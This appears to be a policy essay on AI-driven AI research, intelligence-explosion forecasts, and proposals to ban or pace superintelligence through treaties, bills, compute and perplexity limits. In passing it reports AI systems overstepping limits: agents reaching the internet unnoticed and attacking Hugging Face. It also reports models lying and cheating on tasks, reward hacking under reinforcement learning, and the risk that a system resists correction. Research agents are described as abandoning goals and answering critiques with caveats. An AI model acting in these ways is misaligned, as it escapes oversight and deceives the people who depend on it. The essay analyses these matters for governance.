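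The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. In both projects, they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the usage budget unused. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with an OpenAI model had similar problems.

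Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists whose published views would lead them to expect this sort of result, but it has released the reviews and as many of the agent logs as it can so that others can check the work. The study describes mid-2026 reasonably well but is a poor guide to how long the weakness will last. The team plans to test newer models.

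*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) points to the same weakness. It reran eight research tasks on much faster chips and found no consistent improvement; the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agents lacked good experimental designs, so more compute didn't help. The kind of compute bottleneck Whitfill and Wu studied would matter only once agents were good enough to use all the chips they had.

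### Progress on checkable tasks

AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities the rest of the economy needs. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become superhuman at making training more efficient while improving slowly at work that is hard to score. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but suggest that it could lead to a broad one, because a system optimising for benchmarks might discover a much better way of learning from few examples.

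Even progress within the narrow loop may come in spurts. If AI can improve only some of the necessary parts of training, the parts it can't improve will limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

Ideas also get harder to find in general. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found that steady progress takes ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI's contribution now outweighs that effect. They assumed returns to research of about 1, and used Epoch AI's capabilities index to estimate how much algorithmic improvements raise a model's score. On these figures, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

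Anthropic's best model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the spring of 2026. In a survey, the company's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and engineering is only part of research. But 9% is an average over the period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

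People who expect an explosion can accept this result. In a 2026 comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a member of the AI Futures Project put the overall speed-up from current systems at less than 50% and expected a dramatic change only around full automation. Both sides predict a modest effect today, so finding one does little to decide between them.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known argument that society will absorb AI slowly. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Their framework has four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around the new technology. The last stage takes decades. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric generators. Redesigning factories around power that could go anywhere,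 and adapting training and labour laws to the change, took about forty years.

Narayanan updated the argument in a July conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. A business can use the first kind of agent for the tasks it completes reliably, but ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish the two.

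Software engineering shows how the rest of a job can limit the gain from automating part of it. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. Deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result still take as much work as before, and may take more. Translation software came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is consistent with slow adoption across the economy.

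This kind of evidence is weaker for AI companies themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that builds models, knows their faults and employs the people who use them can avoid much of the delay that a hospital or bank faces. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to slow the research loop, except by limiting the revenue that pays for chips.

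Narayanan's position on self-improvement has shifted somewhat. He earlier told O'Reilly that he and Kapoor expected it to follow the usual pattern of slow diffusion. In AI as Normal Technology's 2025 guide to the framework, they wrote that people could worry less about the speed of capability development, even if AI began to improve itself. In the July talk, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He accepted that it could soon bring large gains in speed and efficiency. But he maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because so many of the obstacles, such as clinical trials, lie outside the lab.

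### What each claim implies for governments

If capability itself grows slowly, governments can work at something close to their usual pace. They can pass a law, see how it works on the next few generations of models, and amend it. If a shortage of compute is slowing progress, they can also influence its speed considerably by controlling chips and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But a government that relied on slow progress would be betting on quantities such as p, which nobody has measured well.

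If absorption is the only step that is slow, the policy advice changes. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to concentrate on deployment, where they think both benefits and risks arise, and on society's resilience. This makes good sense for unemployment, since employers have to reorganise their work before they can do without people, but less sense for harms that need few users. A criminal group with a model that excels at hacking can attack banks before they modernise, and slow absorption makes the danger worse if the banks are also slow to adopt new defences.

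Deployment rules would also have to cover internal deployment, where an acceleration could go unnoticed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed this risk. The participants disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works. But the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start preparing for one now.

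## The case for prohibiting or pausing superintelligence development

Supporters of prohibition want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence before anyone finds out how fast the transition would be. Three non-profits have done much to turn this view into proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement, and ControlAI has drafted a bill for the UK Parliament. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letters of 2023 and 2025 that made the demand widely known.

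### Why supporters want a rule in advance

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that training sets an AI model's parameters automatically and that engineers can't edit them to give the model a particular goal. Companies have only partly succeeded in stopping current models from lying to users and cheating on tasks. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, expect the problem to be much harder with a system more capable than its makers. They also think a failure could be permanent, because the system could prevent people from correcting it.

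A fast transition would leave little time to learn from mistakes. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that in the July incident at OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents found their own way onto the internet and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders is campaigning for a ban, so he has reason to pick alarming cases. Still, a delay like that would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. If r is 2 and the first doubling of AI software takes three months, the tenth takes four days. By the time a company discovered a fault two weeks later, it would have built several better systems that might have the same fault.

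Supporters also think that a rule made after an intelligence explosion starts would come too late. Frontier training now takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so governments can find it. Scher and colleagues warn that better algorithms and more widely available chips could make monitoring impossible, and that waiting makes both more likely. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against smaller first steps because the danger may not become much clearer in time. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, members cited a precedent for acting early. In the 1980s, Baroness Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive for research, long before scientists could keep them alive past that point.

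The faults in current models are good evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would disempower humanity. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything. Scher and colleagues think even 10% is far too high. The case for acting now also depends on how fast AI progresses. If a shortage of chips keeps progress gradual, governments might see problems worsen over several generations of models and still have time to pass a ban.

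### Where a ban would draw the line

The simplest approach is to ban superintelligence itself. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* first proposed to outlaw any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which today's models arguably do already. The version they introduced three weeks later covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* similarly covers systems that could seriously damage national security by making the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police ineffective.

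These definitions describe what supporters fear, but a company might not learn that it had broken the law until it had built the system. The drafts therefore add restrictions that apply earlier.

One is a limit on training compute, which a company can estimate before it starts. The unit is a single arithmetic operation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such limits as an "initial filter" for risky models, and observes that treaty proposals usually set them lower than legislation does. The MIRI draft and the US bill fit that pattern:

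| Operations used in training | Consequence of exceeding the limit | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run | MIRI draft |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of an existing model | MIRI draft |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training | MIRI draft |
| 10^25 | Pause until federal rules are in place | Sanders–Casar bill |

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, so the MIRI draft would have forbidden it and the US bill would not have.

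A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If training efficiency doubles every four and a half months, then after 15 months a company could match the results of a 10^25 FLOP training run with only 10^24 FLOP. For this reason, *Taking control* (2023) proposes an international body that would keep updating the limits.

MIRI's draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on more efficient AI chips and on spreading a training run over many sites. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. This boundary is the hardest to enforce, because the same algorithm may improve both a medical model and a general one. The precedents MIRI cites include the "born secret" doctrine of 1946, under which US law treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment someone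 produces it.

The restriction most directly relevant to an intelligence explosion is on using AI to improve AI. ControlAI's bill would make it a crime to try to have AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has such autonomy if it influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A researcher could still ask a model to write the code for an experiment the researcher had designed. But under the bill, Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models would probably have been a crime in the UK, because AI agents designed every experiment. The bill has no exemption for safety research. A company could also get around the ban by having its staff approve hundreds of AI-written designs a day without reading them closely.

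### The draft international agreement

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would later join. The two governments would form an executive council that acts by unanimous consent. A technical body under the council would track chips, update the compute limits and inspect facilities.

A company planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code, data and expected compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both need to approve the run, and the technical body could halt it partway through. Signatories would move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

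The 16-chip limit makes sense alongside the compute limits. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. But they could reach 10^22 in about a week, so small runs that require approval could still go undetected.

A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to cooperate with any steps the council and the technical body took to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Signatories could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military force against a country or group that appeared to be building superintelligence.

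No government has adopted the draft. Scher and colleagues believe it would work technically if it came into force now, but accept that political will is missing. MIRI therefore suggests starting with domestic tracking of chips, a shared commitment not to use AI against critical infrastructure, and early research on verification methods. The two countries would later test those methods together while negotiating limits on training.

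### Bills in Washington and London

Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose the right to exist.

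Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read literally, this wording could cover many systems far short of superintelligence, since current models sometimes deceive their users.

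Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that shares Sanders's concern about superintelligence, called for a more measured approach.

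Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, is planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, to prohibit models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties. When Khanna described the plan in late September, he had released only a summary. The ban's scope will depend heavily on how the final text defines self-improvement, because AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies.

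In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill on September 8. Individuals who tried to build superintelligence or automate AI research could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and good intentions would be no defence. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial talks twice a year.

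More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government declined, but Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that it is considering narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the next debate for November 13. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, and Sobel presents this one partly as a way to make ministers confront the problem.

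### From a six-month pause to a ban

The campaign for a ban began as a call for a temporary pause. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

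The companies did not pause, and governments did not make them. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year, and has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. In early 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined. The episode is fairly strong evidence that companies will not stop voluntarily while their rivals continue, but little evidence about a ban with inspections and penalties, which nobody has tried.

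*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a treaty for a global moratorium. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it. Campaigners had earlier asked for a six-month pause, but that was too short to solve the control problem, so setting conditions made more sense than setting a date.

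Some proposals call for building the means to halt AI development before deciding whether to use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of chip controls, licences and hardware mechanisms that could block training runs above a set size. MIRI calls its version an "Off Switch" and wants a coordinated halt to follow. A government that doubts an intelligence explosion is close could still want such a switch, because there might not be time to build it later. The Future of Life Institute wants more immediate action, with governments pressing companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

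### The cost of waiting

A long halt would delay medical and scientific advances that could save lives. Supporters reply that people could keep using today's models and that narrow research would continue. Casar, for example, says he is excited about medical breakthroughs and does not want to pause all AI. But Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up some benefits, and they expect that a halt could last decades.

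The case for a halt depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how much safety research would achieve during the halt. In a rough calculation, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. About 60 million people die each year, so even if superintelligence immediately ended all death, removing that risk would justify a delay of about 13 years. If the risk were 1%, the justified delay would be just over one year. If a halt only halved the risk, the justified delay would also halve. Counting future generations would favour a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

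### A sudden restart

A pause on large training runs doesn't by itself stop companies from buying chips or inventing better algorithms. If a company's stock of chips doubled each year and its software became six times as efficient each year, its first model after a two-year pause could use 4 times as many chips and software 36 times as efficient, giving it 144 times the effective compute of the previous model. After a six-month pause, the increase would be about 3.5-fold. With the longer pause, several generations of progress would arrive at once, and developers would lose the chance to discover problems in the weaker models that would have come in between.

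MIRI's draft deals with this by slowing the inputs as well. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close, and the limits on research would slow efficiency gains. The Sanders–Casar pause is more vulnerable to this problem because its limit of 10^25 operations leaves companies free to run smaller experiments. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a separate Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop construction until Congress passes AI safeguards. The bill would limit the accumulation of chips, but researchers could still develop new ideas.

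The 144-fold figure is probably too high for any pause that holds. The largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of compute to develop, and companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training. A sudden restart is still a serious risk for a short pause, which might end before safety research had produced much that would help with the more powerful models.

### Development elsewhere

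Supporters largely accept that one country can't solve the problem alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The direct effect of a UK ban would be even smaller, because Sobel's bill covers only work done in the UK and a company could move its research abroad.

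Casar's bill would pause American development first and direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. He told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Pausing first could show other countries that the United States was serious, but it would also give up part of the American lead before China had promised anything. MIRI's plan avoids that by having both countries accept limits together, provided each can check what the other is doing.

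### Lifting the ban and controlling the enforcers

None of the proposals defines a test that would show superintelligence to be safe. The 2025 statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. Sobel's bill has no end date. The Sanders–Casar pause has a clear end, but the ban on superintelligence does not. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody can write the test until researchers understand the problem better. But this vagueness could keep a ban in place after the danger had passed, or let a government under commercial pressure lift it early.

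A halt might also slow the research that would justify ending it. MIRI's technical body could authorise special training runs for safety work, but some failures may appear only in models more capable than the agreement allows. Researchers would then have to predict those failures from weaker models.

Enforcement would give officials considerable power. Under ControlAI's bill, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the company had broken no law, and could renew the order. The Home Secretary would have to give evidence for the order, consider milder measures and explain any renewal to Parliament. MIRI's agreement would go much further, putting inspectors in every large AI data centre and allowing force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the current path is worse, because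 advanced AI could itself concentrate power in a few hands.

The draft would require any country that used force to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to others and stop once the targeted work stopped. The executive council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. But the council would make decisions unanimously, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block a finding against itself.

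## The case for pacing development by agreed limits

Supporters of pacing want companies to keep improving AI, but only as fast or as far as agreed limits allow. The limits would tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. Supporters hope to gain time for safety work without giving up most of AI's benefits. Many of them run or work at frontier companies, so they know the technology well and also have a stake in its continued development.

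### The July statement

By August 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement first published in July. They warn that automated AI research could advance AI capabilities beyond what people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development. They want the option to slow down in case AI advances faster than its developers can manage, but as Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) points out, they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

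The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

But the signatories did not specify what to limit, by how much, or who would decide. Their personal comments suggest that they don't all want the same thing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion and wants countries and companies to coordinate a slowdown. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of concern inside the companies, but weak evidence of support for any particular limit.

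The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assessed the argument in more detail and found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research. The claims that this automation would be dangerous and that pacing would be a good response rest more on qualitative arguments. IFP still favours preparing now, partly because a public alarmed by an AI disaster might demand cruder measures, such as a broad ban on data centres.

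### Amodei's three steps

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond the July request and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. In January, Amodei had considered slowing down essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026).

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. First, he writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His first reason is open to dispute, since Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent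 speed-up as of August.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
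2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons. Competition law, for example, generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

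Anthropic committed to the first step alone and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. That makes it easier to check compliance with a future limit but doesn't by itself slow development.

Amodei saw little use for extra time in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wants extra time now because current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

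This is a good reason to think time is worth more now than in 2023. But if researchers learn more from each generation of models than from the last, a company can always find a reason to build one more before it slows down. Pacing therefore requires a way to tell when the next model would add more danger than insight.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

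### Limits on speed and limits on level

A limit can apply to how fast AI improves or to how capable it becomes, and the two kinds would work quite differently. Chan and colleagues include a speed limit on capability growth among the measures they want governments to develop.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If governments capped its growth at 100-fold a year, AI could still advance by two years of recent progress in one. An intelligence explosion that would have compressed three years of progress, a thousandfold gain, into one year would then take 18 months. Companies would still be moving faster than ever before, but evaluators, regulators and people building defences would have 50% more time to deal with each new capability.

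With a speed limit, nobody has to know in advance which capability will be dangerous. But companies would still reach that capability at the permitted pace, whether or not anyone was ready for it. A limit on capability level would avoid this by making companies stop at an agreed point until they met certain conditions. But somebody would have to choose that point before seeing the models beyond it. Chan and colleagues suggest using both, pairing the speed limit with concrete safety requirements for continued development.

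Enforcing a speed limit would also require frequent measurement. If effective compute grew a thousandfold in a year, it would grow about 5.6-fold in a quarter. A regulator that collected figures quarterly might not discover a breach until companies had made the equivalent of well over half a year of progress at the recent rate.

### Moving resources away from risky research

IFP considers "pacing" too vague a term for policy and proposes a narrower meaning. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as deploying existing AI more widely or research that makes further automation safer, including work on society's defences.

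Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose release brought a large jump in hacking ability. If pacing only prevented jumps of that size from happening every day, companies could still make rapid progress.

A conditional rule could also attract people who disagree about the future. Somebody who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible gives up little by accepting a threshold they expect no company to cross. But the rule has this political advantage only once the thresholds have numbers, which IFP leaves to later analysis. Encouragement may also be too weak, because a company that expected automated research to put it far ahead of its competitors would need a very large incentive to use its chips for something else.

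Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a firmer version, in which a law or voluntary commitment would restrict how much compute companies spend on making AI more capable. They set three requirements for a definition of such work:

- Restricting it must slow AI progress substantially.
- Companies must not be able to escape the restriction by relabelling what they do.
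- Reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a given activity.

Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt narrow safety work, so that companies can use their remaining compute for it. They would also exempt outside access to models, because it spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI. The boundary is still hard to draw, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, can make it both safer and more useful as a researcher.

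The size of the slowdown would depend on how much research depends on compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with compute making up two thirds of research spending, halving compute would reduce the pace of research to 63% of what it was. The effect would also fade if training efficiency keeps doubling every four and a half months, because half the chips could soon support as many experiments on models of a given ability as all of them did before. The compute limit would therefore have to tighten over time to keep the same effect.

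### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI's proposal instead measures the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki argued that AI companies should compare how well their models predict text before any training on narrower goals.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a test text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

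perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 1.60 gives a perplexity of 4.95, and a loss of 1.50 gives 4.48. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among five equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 onwards, has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The losses below come from OpenAI, and the perplexities follow from the formula:

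| Stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

Pachocki does not know what the capabilities in the last row will be and thinks current tests may not cover them. He also expects the main methods of checking models for misaligned behaviour to work less well by then. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes his proposed solution in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Companies would commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow in the same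 way.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea on the company's behalf in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would loosen those limits as confidence in safety methods grows and human capabilities increase. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

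The writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI would indeed let every limit move eventually, but a limit that companies could pass only after inventing a better monitoring method might hold for years if that proved difficult. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI has not yet fixed a number for the first limit or a test for the milestone, and neither of its posts names an outside body to check them.

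Perplexity does have advantages over the alternatives. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete as models mastered them, whereas loss has remained a useful measure of progress. Loss also reflects both better algorithms and more chips, so a limit on it, unlike one on training compute, would not weaken as training became more efficient. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who similarly says that perplexity is a better guide than compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency gains.

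### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), in which he welcomed the exchange of data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and he warns that a limit based on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

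Reinforcement learning happens after the training stage that perplexity measures, and it can have large effects. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. That 22-point gap is larger than the 16 points that Anthropic's best model gained in just over a year on Epoch AI's similar index. A limit based only on loss would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o3.

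Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to them. If anything, the true slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies unable to improve the first stage would put their best people and most of their chips into the later ones.

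Kaplan fears that this shift could be more dangerous than the progress it replaced. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high-scoring results, which the model may get by cheating. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a way to measure which training pressures make misaligned traits more common. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has measured whether a world with capped loss and more reinforcement learning would be worse than one with neither.

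Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models, so loosening the limit could cause the same sudden jump as ending a short pause.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token without improving the predictions, as Davidmanheim points out. If one company split the same code into 10% more tokens, a loss of 0.76 would become 0.69, in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. But each company also tests its models on its own private code, so an outside evaluator would have to run every model on the same secret text. A company might still evade the limit by stopping the first stage early and continuing the same training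 later under another name.

Perplexity can still be useful. Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements, and Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared ones. Their exchange suggests that any workable limit would have to cover all of training, including the later stages. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws aimed at the scale of the first training stage would become less effective as companies turned to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer.

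### Commitments that companies make alone

Companies already set limits for themselves in their safety frameworks. Usually, if a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards before it goes further. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which the company has defined as progress twice as fast as the average from 2018 to 2024. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold, because most of the evidence is internal.

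Such commitments can work as triggers only if the company acts on them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

The July signatories make much the same point when they ask governments to get involved. But a company with rivals can use this point to justify almost any speed. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that frontier companies increasingly judge a model's risk by how much it adds to some baseline. If the baseline is what competitors have already released, each company can relax its standards because another has. Total risk can then rise while every company reports that it has added very little.

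Anthropic warns against uncontrolled self-improvement while competing to build the most capable models, which makes it awkward for the company to call for restraint.

Amodei believes that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. A pause by Anthropic alone might not have slowed anyone else. Still, the February decision suggests that voluntary limits last only as long as a company thinks it can keep to them, which is a reason to put the limits into law.

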